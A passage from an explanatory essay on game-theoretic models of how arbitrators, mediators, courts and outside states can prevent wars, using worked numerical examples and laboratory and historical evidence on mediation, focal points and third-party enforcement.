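Some risk of war therefore remains even when an arbitrator can enforce any award. Bester and Wärneryd show that a completely peaceful arrangement exists only if war is destructive enough, which in this example means destroying at least about 23 percent of the prize. If war destroyed a quarter of the prize, a strong side would expect only 0.4875 from fighting and would accept half. The result also covers the parties' own negotiations, because any bargaining procedure ends in some combination of divisions and risks of war that an arbitrator could have offered.

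Peace is therefore also easier when both sides are likely to be strong. If the chance of being strong were 0.8 instead of 0.7, a strong side would expect 0.48 from war, so it would again accept half. Whether states would arm more as a result is a separate question.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, use this kind of arbitrator as their benchmark. They look for the plan that makes war least likely when each side reports its strength in private. In the plan their formulas give for the example, two weak sides get half each. If one side is strong and the other weak, the strong one gets 0.7 and the weak one 0.3. If both say they are strong, the arbitrator gives them half each with probability 3/7 and otherwise lets them fight.

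The arbitrator walks away so that weak sides have no reason to lie. A weak side that admits its weakness gets 0.5 against another weak side and 0.3 against a strong one, for an average of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36. If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.7 from a weak opponent. Against a strong opponent, it gets 0.5 with probability 3/7 and otherwise fights a war and loses everything. Its average is again 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 3/7 × 0.5 = 0.36, so it gains nothing by lying.

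A strong side also has no reason to stay out. It expects 0.3 × 0.7 from weak opponents and 0.7 × (3/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × 0.4) from strong ones, which adds up to 0.52, the same as it expects from war. War occurs only if both sides are strong and the arbitrator walks away, so the probability of war is 0.7 × 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.28.

### The same result without any power

This plan needs enforcement because a strong side would otherwise reject its award against a weak opponent. Once it receives 0.7, it knows that the opponent is weak and that a war would bring it 0.8.

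A mediator has to recommend a settlement that both sides will accept voluntarily. *Arbitration in Anarchy* (2020) applies the same condition to arbitrators with no state behind them, requiring that the parties consent to the process and that the settlement be self-enforcing. Hörner and colleagues prove that in their model the best mediator prevents exactly as many wars as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement.

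The mediator also hears each side in private, and it treats two weak sides or two strong sides as the arbitrator did. But when one side is strong and the other weak, two-thirds of the time the mediator recommends 0.8 for the strong side and 0.2 for the weak one, and both accept because neither could do better by fighting. The other third of the time, it recommends half each. The strong side's average against a weak opponent is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as the arbitrator gave it.

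A strong side accepts half from a weak opponent that it could defeat because it does not know that the opponent is weak. The mediator also recommends half to some pairs of strong sides. For a strong side, the chance of facing a weak opponent and hearing "half" is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, and the chance of facing a strong opponent and hearing "half" is 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. So when it hears "half", there is a 25 percent chance that its opponent is weak. War is then worth 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as the recommendation, and by assumption the strong side accepts.

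A strong side would not gain by posing as weak and then attacking either, since it would fight every time and still expect 0.52. The risk of war is again 28 percent.

Now suppose the two sides announce their strength directly to each other, with no private channel. A weak side that tells the truth reveals its weakness to a strong opponent, which will insist on 0.8. Honesty gives a weak side an expected payoff of only 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29, so a harsher punishment is needed to deter it from claiming to be strong. When both sides say they are strong, the talks must now break down six times in seven. Lying then also gives a weak side 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1/7 × 0.5 = 0.29, and the risk of war rises to 0.7 × 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.42.

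| | Arbitrator who can enforce | Mediator who can only recommend | Open, truthful talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Half each | Half each | Half each |
| One strong, one weak | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.2 two times in three, otherwise half each | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Both strong | Half each 3 times in 7, otherwise war | Half each 3 times in 7, otherwise war | Half each 1 time in 7, otherwise war |
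| Risk of war | 28% | 28% | 42% |

Open talks are still better than disclosing nothing. Without disclosure, the best fixed proposal gives one side a 0.8 share and the other 0.2. The side with the smaller share fights whenever it is strong, which is 70 percent of the time.

Hörner and colleagues compare the mediator with short talks in which both sides speak at once. They show that these talks cannot match the mediator, even when the sides sometimes lie. They found no improvement in simulations with a second round of talks, but they have not proved that longer conversations would never help.

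The mediator's advantage over open talks in this example also requires each side's chance of being strong to be between 60 and 75 percent. Above 75 percent, a strong side will accept half without any talks. Below 60 percent, strong opponents are so rare that a strong side would refuse half even from a mediator who hides the other side's type, and open talks do just as well as the best mediation.

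Even so, the result bears on an old dispute about whether international institutions can do anything without a powerful state behind them. In this model, managing information well can fully replace force. Hörner and colleagues connect the result with "shuttle diplomacy", in which a mediator meets each side separately, as Henry Kissinger did in the Middle East in the 1970s and Jimmy Carter did at Camp David. They cite figures showing that 30 percent of international crises between 1918 and 2001 had a mediator, as did 46 percent of those since 1990.

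The argument fits a mediator much better than a court. Judges do not normally hear one side in secret, and they publish their reasons. Hörner and colleagues note that World Trade Organization rules require disputants to see each other's communications. A tribunal that follows such rules cannot hide a weak side among strong ones, so its hearings resemble the open talks in the table.

### When asking in private does not help

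The mediator must be willing to let a war happen. When both sides say they are strong, each would accept half, since a war between them would give each only 0.4. A mediator who wants peace will be tempted to recommend an even split every time instead of walking away four times in seven. But a weak side that expects this will claim to be strong. With the arbitrator's awards from the example, lying would give it 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56, while honesty would give it 0.36.

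The arbitrator could remove the temptation only by giving everyone half in all cases, and a strong side would then refuse to take part because it expects 0.52 from war. Hörner and colleagues show more generally that, in their model, an arbitrator who cannot commit to walking away will not persuade both sides to take part. A mediator who cannot commit does no better than open talks. Professional mediators may be able to make the threat to walk away believable, because they have reputations to protect over many cases. A government would find this harder if its own public were pressing it to stop a war. A court would also find it hard, since it normally has to decide any case within its jurisdiction.

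Hörner and colleagues also assume that a failed mediation leaves the war itself unchanged. Most models of arbitration make this assumption, but Balzer and Schneider (2019) drop it in *Belief Management and Optimal Arbitration*. In the example, when the mediator walks away, each side learns that the other claims to be strong. Real governments might respond by calling up more troops or attacking sooner.

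The kind of private information matters even more. Fey and Ramsay study disputes in which each side is unsure of the other's cost of fighting, which includes its resolve and how much it cares about the prize. They prove that a mediator who learns only what the parties disclose can achieve only outcomes that the parties could also reach by talking directly. Their theorem covers mediators with any bias or none, and every bargaining procedure in which a side can choose war instead of a settlement.

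In the example with B's two possible costs, the mediator privately asks B whether war would cost it 0.2 or 0.05. If the mediator passes the answer on, a B whose cost is 0.2 will say 0.05, because A will then demand 0.65 instead of 0.8. If the mediator keeps the answer secret, B has no reason to lie, but A learns nothing and demands 0.8 as before.

A mediator can gain by hiding B's strength from A, but not by hiding B's costs. A expects p − c_A from a war, which does not depend on B's costs, so any settlement that A prefers to war is one it will still prefer after learning them. B's strength affects p, A's chance of winning, so if A learns that B is weak, it may reject a division that it would otherwise have accepted.

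Fey and Ramsay's proof shows how the parties can do without the mediator. Each side announces its cost and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. Neither side can bias the result as long as the other chooses its number at random, so they can use the result to select a settlement with the same odds as the mediator would have.

A mediator can still help by bringing outside knowledge, as Gates did. The parties may also not yet know what a settlement is worth to them. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who goes back and forth between the parties, helping each discover that value privately while proposing terms. In the model, they always reach an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot guarantee.

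The evidence from actual mediation is mixed. Fey and Ramsay reanalyzed data on 688 disputes between states, in which an earlier study had found that mediation promoted peaceful settlement. They separated mediators who only passed on information from those who did more, and found that passing on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended unless the mediator had its own source of information. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, however, reports that mediation aimed at what the sides do not know about each other works very well, and better than coercion. Both findings could be right if the successful mediators already knew a good deal. *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) makes that argument for civil wars, on the grounds that experienced diplomats who know the country and the combatants are harder to mislead.

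### The laboratory test

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (*Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, 2020) tested the model of Hörner and colleagues directly. They recruited 144 people, mostly undergraduates at Columbia and Barnard, who earned $28 on average. Two players had to divide 100 points. If they failed to agree, 30 points disappeared. A strong player facing a weak one then took the remaining 70, while players of equal strength got 35 each. Each player had a one in two chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a one in three chance in the other half.

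After some practice rounds without communication, every participant played three versions of the game, with a new partner in each round:

- In direct talks, the players sent each other a message saying "strong" or "weak", or stayed silent, and then made their demands.
- With a computer mediator, they sent the message to a program that followed the best plan from the theory, which the experimenters explained and displayed on a screen throughout.
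- With a human mediator, a third participant received the messages and decided what to recommend.

When each player had an even chance of being strong, the computer recommended 50 points each for two weak players. For a strong player facing a weak one, it recommended 70 points for the strong player with probability 5/8 and an even split otherwise. If both players said they were strong, it recommended an even split half of the time and ended the mediation the other half. In theory, all players tell the truth and accept the recommendations, and 87.5 percent of disputes end in peace. If each player has a one in three chance of being strong, the best plan brings peace in 77.8 percent of disputes.

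| | Weak players who admitted it | Disputes that ended in peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong one time in two** | | |
| Direct talks | 31% | 57% |
| Human mediator | 38% | 50% |
| Computer mediator | 57% | 55% |
| **Strong one time in three** | | |
| Direct talks | 30% | 49% |
| Human mediator | 49% | 40% |
| Computer mediator | 64% | 46% |

Privacy made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not make peace more common. The computer mediator did no better than direct talks, and human mediators did worse. Human mediators also found it hard to walk away. When each player was equally likely to be strong or weak and both claimed to be strong, human mediators quit 36 percent of the time, while the computer quit half of the time.

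Lying caused part of the shortfall, because the computer walked out more often when weak players claimed to be strong. The other large cause was that strong players who had told the truth rejected more than a third of the even splits the computer recommended to them.

Casella and colleagues prove that a strong player has good reason to reject the mediator's recommendation and fight as soon as anyone lies. In the example with a 0.7 chance of being strong, a strong side was exactly indifferent between war and peace when the mediator recommended half. If one weak side in ten now claims to be strong, some of the opponents for whom the mediator recommends half are liars, and the chance that the opponent is weak rises from 25 percent to about 25.5 percent. War is then worth about 0.502 to the strong side, which is more than the half it would get from peace.

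If strong sides kept accepting half, the lies would raise the risk of war only from 28 to about 30 percent. But if every strong side refuses, as is now in its interest, the risk rises to about 66 percent, well above the 42 percent under open talks. Distrust can have a similar effect even when everybody is honest. If a strong side expects other strong sides to refuse half, its own acceptance matters only when the opponent is weak. Fighting a weak opponent is worth 0.8, more than the half it would get by accepting, so it should refuse too.

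The strong players in the experiment did not go that far, and on average they accepted more even splits than the theory predicts when some players lie. Their choices caused many wars but hardly affected their own earnings. In the sessions with even odds, 93 percent of the strong players lost less than 5 percent of what they could have earned by responding perfectly to the others.

Lies were less destructive in the sessions where each player had a one in three chance of being strong, because the best plan there hides nothing. A strong player hears either a recommendation of 70 points, which reveals that the opponent said "weak", or no recommendation. Peace was still far less common than the theory predicts. Weak players often claimed strength, and some strong players claimed weakness and then rejected the even split that followed. The strong players lost nothing by lying, since they took 70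 points from a weak opponent either way.

Governments have more at stake than students and may calculate more carefully, but they also have more reason to suspect each other of lying. Casella and colleagues suggest changing the plan to give the parties a clear reason to accept, instead of leaving them indifferent. If each party is equally likely to be strong or weak, a mediator who never hid the fact that an opponent was weak could bring peace in 80 percent of disputes if everyone were honest, compared with 87.5 percent for the best plan. Under this changed plan, honest strong players would do better by accepting an even split even if a few of the others lied.

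## The case that a verdict gives both sides a focal point

A mediator's recommendation works only if each side expects the other to accept it. In some disputes, the two sides lack only that expectation. Neither would gain by fighting, but each may hold out because it thinks the other will back down. An outsider who says publicly which side should give way might then prevent a war without uncovering any secrets or punishing anyone.

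### Two sides that both fear war

Suppose A and B claim the same island, worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, but the war now costs each side 0.7. Each government must choose whether to insist on the whole island or yield, without knowing the other's choice. If only one insists, it takes the island. If both yield, they share it equally. If both insist, they fight, and A expects 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 while B expects 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3.

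| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | A gets −0.1, B gets −0.3 | A gets 1, B gets 0 |
| A yields | A gets 0, B gets 1 | Each gets 0.5 |

Each side wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If B is going to insist, A does better by yielding, which gives it 0 instead of −0.1. If B is going to yield, A does better by insisting, which gives it 1 instead of 0.5. The same is true for B. Game theorists call this game chicken, or hawk-dove. It has two stable outcomes, in which A insists and B yields or the reverse, and the payoffs alone do not determine which will occur.

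If neither side can predict the other, there is a third equilibrium in which both choose at random, with odds that leave the rival indifferent between insisting and yielding. Suppose B insists with probability b. A then expects −0.1b + (1 − b) = 1 − 1.1b from insisting and 0.5(1 − b) from yielding. These are equal when b is 5/6, or about 83 percent. The same calculation for B gives a 62.5 percent chance that A insists. Both insist in 0.625 × 0.833, or about 52 percent, of such disputes, and these end in war even though each government knew that war would be worse than giving way.

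The stronger side insists less often because the weaker side has more to fear from a war, so even a small chance that the stronger side will insist is enough to make the weaker side hesitate. On average A gets 0.08 and B gets 0.19.

Now suppose a tribunal announces that the island belongs to B. If A expects B to rely on the verdict and insist, A does best by yielding, and if B expects A to yield, B does best by insisting. These expectations come true because both sides hold them, and the risk of war falls from 52 percent to zero. A may comply even if it thinks the judges ruled badly. Before the hearing, if each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 0.5 minus its legal costs, much more than it could expect without a tribunal.

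### From the department store to the courtroom

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A focal point is an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would meet someone in New York City if the two had arranged nothing. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. A third party can also create a focal point. If a department store put up a sign telling separated shoppers to meet at the information booth, the sign would probably work even though no shopper had agreed to obey it.

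Schelling thought that an outsider's suggestion could work for rivals over an island as well as for lost shoppers, even though the rivals care very much who gets the island and the shoppers do not care where they meet. Drivers in a traffic jam will obey a bystander who starts directing cars. The bystander cannot punish them, but a driver who sees the cross traffic waved on expects it to move, and so waits.

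In one of Schelling's experiments, one person had lost $16 and another had found it. When they could not agree on how to split it, each had to write down a final demand, and both would get nothing if the demands totaled more than $16. A respected mediator proposed $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and every subject accepted.

Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast applied the idea to an international court in *Ideas, Interests, and Institutions* (1993). The members of the European Community all wanted a common market, but the many ways to organize it favored different countries. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that West Germany could not keep out cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur, because it contained too little alcohol. The ruling established that a product sold lawfully in one member state should normally be allowed into the others. Garrett and Weingast argue that this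 principle gave the governments a focal point for their later agreement on a single market. The example does not isolate the effect of a focal point, because national courts apply European law and can penalize a government for ignoring it.

The legal scholar Richard McAdams made the general argument in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000). Economists usually assume that law changes behavior only through penalties. McAdams argues that a judgment also works like the bystander's signal, by changing what each party expects the other to do. Medieval Iceland had courts for several hundred years but no police or sheriffs to enforce their judgments. If a loser refused to comply, the winner's relatives had to use force. McAdams argues that both parties expected the side favored by the court to fight for its award, so the loser had reason to give way even if convinced that the court was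 wrong.

Ginsburg and McAdams's *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004) extended the theory to tribunals that settle disputes between states, including the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court at The Hague. The UN Security Council can enforce that court's judgments but never has, as Garay, Hathaway and Zhang note in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (2026). Even so, states have substantially complied with almost all of the court's decisions since its Nicaragua case in the 1980s, according to Llamzon's *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2008).

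States most often go to the court over territory. This fits the theory, because two neighbors may need an agreed border more than they need any particular one. But we would see the same pattern if governments sent the court only disputes they did not much want to fight over.

### How well do people follow a signal?

An experiment can remove the penalties, reputations and allies that complicate real cases. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) had 95 students play a hawk-dove game for about nine rounds, each time against a different opponent. If both players yielded, each got $1, and if both insisted, each lost $1. If only one insisted, that player got $2 and the other got nothing. In theory, players without a signal insist half of the time.

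In some sessions, the players received a public message before each round recommending that one of them insist and the other yield. The experimenters told them they could ignore it.

| Source of the message | Choices that matched the recommendation |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| A spinner, spun in front of everyone | 65% |
| A student leader chosen at random | 74% |
| A student leader chosen for a high quiz score | 76% |

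Without a message, 51 percent of choices happened to match what a message would have recommended. Recommendations from a spinner affected choices, although nobody could have thought the spinner wise or legitimate. People followed the two kinds of leader about equally often, but only the quiz winners did clearly better than the spinner.

Players followed advice to yield about 14 percentage points more often than advice to insist. If that gap also held for the quiz winners, about 83 percent of the players told to yield and 69 percent of those told to insist followed the advice. Both players would then have insisted in roughly 12 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent if each had insisted half of the time. By this rough estimate, the message halved the number of fights.

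Partial compliance matters more in the dispute over the island. A will yield to a verdict for B only if it thinks B is more than 83 percent likely to insist. B will yield to a verdict for A if it thinks A is more than 62.5 percent likely to insist. If winners insisted only 69 percent of the time, as the students did, B would obey a verdict against it and A would not. A tribunal therefore has to be much more convincing when it rules against the stronger side.

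### When no signal can help

A verdict for one side works as a signal only if the other side prefers yielding to war. A side prefers yielding only if its cost of war exceeds its chance of winning, which is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With the costs of 0.2 used in earlier examples, each side does better by insisting, whatever it expects the other to do, so the loser of a verdict fights.

If fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.5, war is worth 0.1 to A and −0.1 to B. A insists, B yields, and A gets the island even if the court awarded it to B.

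McAdams accepts this limit and gives the example of an unusually fierce fighter who expects to gain by fighting over property. Only penalties will restrain such a person. The limit also appeared in the laboratory experiments of McAdams and Nadler's *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008), where a legal rule in a property dispute changed behavior only when the parties had some need to coordinate.

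A winner-take-all verdict can be a focal point only when the damage a war would do to each side outweighs what that side could expect to win. A dispute over a strip of borderland may meet this condition, and so may almost any dispute between nuclear powers.

An award that divides the prize can work even at costs of 0.2, where both sides prefer any share for A between 0.4 and 0.8 to war. If A holds out for 0.8 and B for 0.6, their demands total 1.4 and they go to war. A tribunal that awards A 0.55 gives each side a reason to expect the other to settle there, much as the mediator did with the $16.

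Two parties might pay a tribunal to name a division they could have named themselves because they see too many acceptable divisions and each side holds out for a different one. A verdict can settle on one. But governments can usually keep talking, and they can split the difference or copy an earlier treaty. The 52 percent risk of war is also based on the assumption that both sides choose once, without communicating. Governments in real crises often have time to watch each other and back down, so the figure probably overstates how often rivals who fear war blunder into one.

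### Why not toss a coin?

McAdams argues that although a spinner can coordinate two players, a coin toss would be a poor substitute for a court, because tosses are so cheap that they would attract false claims. Suppose governments generally leave an island to whoever holds it, so a government without a claim gets nothing. If a coin decided every dispute, that government could invent a claim and win an island half the time. Holders could not tell sincere claimants from bluffers, so they would often refuse to toss.

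A tribunal that examines evidence makes bluffing less attractive. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the tribunal mistakenly rules for a baseless claimant one time in ten, and the loser pays costs of 0.15. The bluffer expects 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.15 = −0.035, so it does not bring a claim. If a coin toss decided the case at the same cost, the bluffer would expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.425.

Evidence and legal reasoning also make a result harder to reopen. The loser of a coin toss can ask for another toss, which is as likely to go one way as the other. But a competent tribunal that considered the same treaties and maps again would probably reach the same decision.

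McAdams develops another advantage of reasoning in *The Expressive Power of Adjudication* (2005). Two neighbors may both accept that the holder keeps the land and still fight because each honestly believes it is the holder. A judgment can clear up the ambiguity for them and, unlike a coin toss, which resolves only one dispute, guide other neighbors before they quarrel.

A verdict must be public to serve as a focal point, because each side must know that the other has received it, and that the other knows this too. If a judge told A and B the verdict in separate letters, and neither knew that the other had one, A could not count on B to act on it. A mediator, by contrast, can prevent wars by keeping secrets.

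A court's announcement also has to stand out. When newspapers, generals and clergy are all proposing boundaries, one more proposal has little effect. But an official court may be the only body of its kind to rule on the question. If people see others obey its rulings, they will expect others to obey the next one, and the court's influence grows.

An experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues, which McAdams describes, suggests why neutrality matters. Two players could coordinate on payoffs of 5 each, or on 7 for one and 3 for the other. When the experimenter recommended the same unequal split for all six games, more than half of the players kept to the equal split instead. When the recommendation favored each side in turn, all players eventually followed it. A court that always favored the same states might likewise lose its influence, because the others would look for a different focal point.

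### Territorial disputes since 1945

In *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?* (2011), Paul Huth, Sarah Croco and Benjamin Appel studied territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000, including 82 disputes in the years after 1960. They argue that international law creates a focal point only when the relevant principles are unambiguous and clearly favor one side.

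They examined when states tried to change the territorial status quo through negotiation rather than force, when they reached a final settlement, and when they preferred arbitration or a court to bilateral talks. The results strongly and consistently supported their argument that clear law helps leaders settle by making it easier to decide who gets what.

Huth, Croco and Appel (2013), in *Bringing Law to the Table*, examined the terms of every negotiated settlement of a territorial dispute in the same period. States with a strong legal advantage were more likely to get favorable terms, and states without a strong claim were more likely to get unfavorable ones. The terms therefore followed the law to some extent, even though the parties had reached these settlements themselves.

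PoliSciData's *When Law Deters and When It Provokes Force in Territorial Disputes* reports that in a 2012 study by the same researchers, a state with a clear legal advantage was less likely to start using force but more likely to escalate once a dispute had become militarized. Huth and colleagues suggest that such a state uses its legal claim to justify coercion. Another possible reason, based on the island game, is that a favored state insists because it expects its rival to yield, so if the rival fights anyway, the conflict is between two governments that both mean to insist. Clear law might therefore make wars less frequent but more severe when they do occur.

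All three studies measure the strength of each side's legal claim, not the effect of a court's ruling. When the law is clear, both governments can predict the verdict and settle without one. The findings therefore support the view that a legal answer can become a focal point, but they do not show that judges can create a focal point where the law is unclear. Legal strength is also not assigned at random, since a state with the better claim may already hold the land or have more support from other states.

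### Vague law, rival courts and hidden threats

Vague law is a problem because a court is most useful in the cases where its judgment is easiest to question. McAdams expects adjudication to help when the parties honestly disagree about a rule or a fact. But if the treaties and maps support both claims, the loser can say that different judges would have ruled differently, and may doubt that the winner will risk a war over the verdict. A clear judgment can work even when the law is vague, since each side only needs to expect the other to follow it. If the judgment leaves part of the boundary undefined, the parties can still fight over that part.

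Rival courts could be worse than no court. Suppose one tribunal awards the island to A and another awards it to B. If A expects both sides to follow the first and B expects both to follow the second, both insist and war is certain, whereas the risk without any tribunal was 52 percent. International courts have multiplied since the 1990s, and a government that expects to lose in one has a reason to look for another.

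Courts also compete with focal points that no court created, such as a river, an armistice line or possession. McAdams notes that if everybody already drove on the right, an unenforced order to drive on the left would probably fail. A verdict that awards an island to the side that does not hold it could fail for the same reason.

The effect of a focal point is hardest to separate from that of a threat. A loser who yields does so because the winner might otherwise fight, and McAdams describes law as directing the penalties that the parties can impose on each other. Nadler (2017) contrasts McAdams's view with that of the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who argues that coercion is almost always involved when law makes a difference. The experiments support McAdams, since a spinner cannot coerce anyone.

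The Icelandic courts are weaker evidence for the focal point view. In Richard Posner's account, which McAdams quotes, a judgment made it easier for the winner to rally relatives and for the loser's potential allies to stay out of the fight. This would have changed who was likely to win, as well as what each side expected the other to do. A verdict between states may also bring other governments over to the winner's side.

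## The case that other parties enforce the verdict

A government that loses a verdict may be willing to fight its opponent but not to face everyone else as well. In the running example, A obeys a verdict against it only if defiance brings a penalty of at least 0.4 on top of its losses from the war. B cannot impose that penalty, because the 0.4 already accounts for everything B's army can do, but other governments, trading partners or A's own voters could. However, outsiders get no share of the island and lose something by punishing A, so they need a reason to do it.

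### Merchants who shun a defaulter

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how medieval merchants could trust strangers when no state would pursue a cheat who had gone home. Their example was the fairs of Champagne, the center of European trade around 1200. Their answer involves a judge who cannot collect debts, called the law merchant after the commercial code of the time.

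In their model, two merchants who will never meet again make a deal. If both are honest, each earns 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner loses money. If everyone knew how everyone else had behaved, merchants could boycott the cheats and would need no judge. If they knew nothing about each other's past, a cheat would lose no future business, and everybody would cheat.

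The judge supplies the missing information. Before a deal, a merchant can pay the judge to find out whether the other merchant has an unpaid judgment. A merchant who is cheated can complain, at a cost, and the judge orders the cheat to pay damages. Paying the damages is voluntary, but the judge records any judgment that goes unpaid.

Let α be what a cheat earns, Q the cost of checking a partner's record, f what it costs the cheat to pay the judgment, and δ the value today of earning 1 in the next period. Merchants stay honest, and would pay a judgment if they owed one, when

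α − 1 ≤ f ≤ (1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the gain from cheating, and the right side is the value of all future deals to a merchant in good standing. The damages must also cover the cost of complaining, or victims would not bother.

In the most extreme case that Milgrom and colleagues work out, cheating brings 7, checking a record costs a third, and δ is 0.9. Future deals are then worth 2/3 × 9 = 6, which equals a cheat's gain over trading honestly. A judgment of 6 is therefore the smallest that deters cheating and the largest that a cheat would pay. Half of the payment is lost when assets change hands, so the victim receives 3, which equals the cost of complaining.

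Exclusion can therefore enforce a judgment only up to the value of future trade. Milgrom and colleagues note that judges at the fairs had to keep awards below what a merchant would lose by staying away.

Strangers shun a defaulter out of self-interest. Someone with an unpaid judgment expects others to cheat him, so he has no reason to be honest himself, and a merchant who trusted him would lose money. Merchants pay to check records because the judge hears complaints only from those who did. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, stresses how little information this takes. Merchants only need to know whether a partner has an unpaid judgment, whereas a public blockchain records every transaction.

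The judge could be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants can resist a judge who threatens to report a false debt, if each expects that paying once would invite endless demands. They concede that it is harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a real debt. In the example, a defaulter with a hidden record would make 6.67 on each deal, after paying for the check, and could share that profit with the judge. Guha argues in *Collusion at Champagne* that the model fails for this reason and so cannot explain why the fairs lasted for centuries.

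The history is also doubtful. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find that public courts enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and by the 1260s their fair-wardens could confiscate goods, fine people and imprison them. The counts did use exclusion against people beyond their reach. After men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count himself threatened to ban all merchants from Piacenza unless the victims were compensated. The model shows that a judge without force could sustain honest trade, but the fairs are not an example of this.

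### Why a state might punish on another's behalf

*Courts as Coordinators* (Johns 2012) makes a related argument about states. In its model, going to court is costly and reveals no private information, the ruling binds nobody, and the parties can bargain before and after it. The ruling still matters because it coordinates states with no stake in the dispute. These states punish a loser who defies the ruling so that they can benefit from using the court themselves later.

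States accept such a court because they can win the disputes they care about most in exchange for losing others. Suppose A and B have two disputes. A values the first prize at 1 and the second at 0.15, and B's values are the reverse. If they split both prizes, each gets 0.575. Now suppose that whoever sues wins, and that a suit costs 0.2. Each side sues only over the prize it values at 1, because a suit over the other would cost more than that prize is worth to it. Each ends up with 0.8.

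A simplified condition, which is not Johns's own, shows when an outsider would punish. Let e be the cost of punishing a defier and q the chance that the outsider needs the court in any period. Let v be the value of a court-backed win, compared with what the outsider would get without the court. If a state that refuses to punish loses the court's protection for good, it punishes when

e < q × v × δ/(1 − δ)

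Suppose punishing costs 0.02, the outsider needs the court in 5 percent of periods, and δ is again 0.9. The outsider then punishes if 0.02 is less than 0.05 × v × 9 = 0.45v, which means a win must be worth more than about 0.044. That is less than a twentieth of the value of the island A and B are fighting over.

But the value a win must have before an outsider will punish the defier rises quickly. An outsider that needs the court once in 200 periods will punish only if a win is worth more than about 0.44. The threshold is the same for an outsider that needs the court as often as before but loses 0.2 by punishing because the defier is its main trading partner. It is also the same if the outsider loses only 0.02 a period but the defier never gives in, because the discounted losses add up to 0.2. If the outsider rarely needs the court and the defier is its main trading partner, a win would have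 to be worth more than four times the island.

The condition also assumes that the court's protection has value. If each outsider expects the others to ignore verdicts, v is zero and nobody punishes, however small the burden. Either enforcing or ignoring the court's verdicts can persist as the general practice, because each outsider does what it expects the others to do.

Other states can easily cut off a state that failed to punish, since they save money by not enforcing verdicts in its favor. But they have to remember who failed. The law merchant keeps a record and turns away anyone who did not check it. The International Court of Justice has no similar rule, so a government that ignored every earlier verdict can still sue there.

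### How large the penalty can be

If each outsider loses 0.02 by punishing A and can impose an equal loss on A, twenty of them must act to impose the 0.4 loss needed to make A comply. If the ruling goes against B, ten are enough, since B needs a penalty of only 0.2. Without a ruling, some outsiders might punish A and others B, and neither side would have much reason to give way. With a ruling, the outsiders can all punish the same side.

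Some penalties require no sacrifice from outsiders. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman explains compliance with international law by three mechanisms, which Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) calls his "three Rs". Under retaliation, the victim punishes the violator. Under reciprocity, the victim stops keeping its own side of the bargain. Under reputation, other states become less willing to make agreements with the violator. Retaliation and reciprocity work poorly in treaties with many members, because breaking the rules in response also hurts members that kept them. Reputation works without outside sacrifice because a government that declines a risky treaty is protecting its own interests, like the merchant who avoids a defaulter.

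A verdict can make reputation more effective as a means of enforcement. Before a ruling, other governments may believe A when it says it honestly reads the old treaty differently, but defiance is harder to excuse once a tribunal has ruled. *International Tribunals* argues that a tribunal should be judged by how far it promotes compliance with the underlying rule, whether the parties settle early, litigate to the end or ignore the result.

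Reputation alone is unlikely to hold back a state with a province at stake. With δ at 0.9, a penalty of 0.4 means losing about 0.044 in every future period. An island worth 1 in total yields 0.1 per period, so A would have to lose nearly half as much from other governments' distrust as it gains from the island, in every future period. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* starts from the same difficulty, that international law looks powerless in matters of security if a violator loses only future treaties. The article proposes that a violation also marks a state as a threat. Neighbors who see A that way may arm or form alliances against it, which could hurt A far more than losing a few treaties.

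Guzman observes in *The Cost of Credibility* that most international agreements do not require the parties to take disputes to court. This is puzzling if verdicts increase what a state loses by breaking a promise, because governments that want others to trust them should then welcome courts. He explains that, unlike damages for breach of contract, which go to the other party, much of what a state loses in reputation benefits nobody. When A loses 0.4 because outsiders shun it, B does not receive the 0.4. States that expect an occasional violation may therefore prefer a less reliable promise with a smaller penalty for breaking it.

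Outside penalties may also weaken other reasons for keeping a promise. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from private contracts that the threat of coercion reduces voluntary cooperation, and argue that the same could happen between states.

### The loser's own voters

People at home may also punish a leader for giving up land. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, argue that leaders who fear this go to court because a concession is easier to justify when judges have ordered it.

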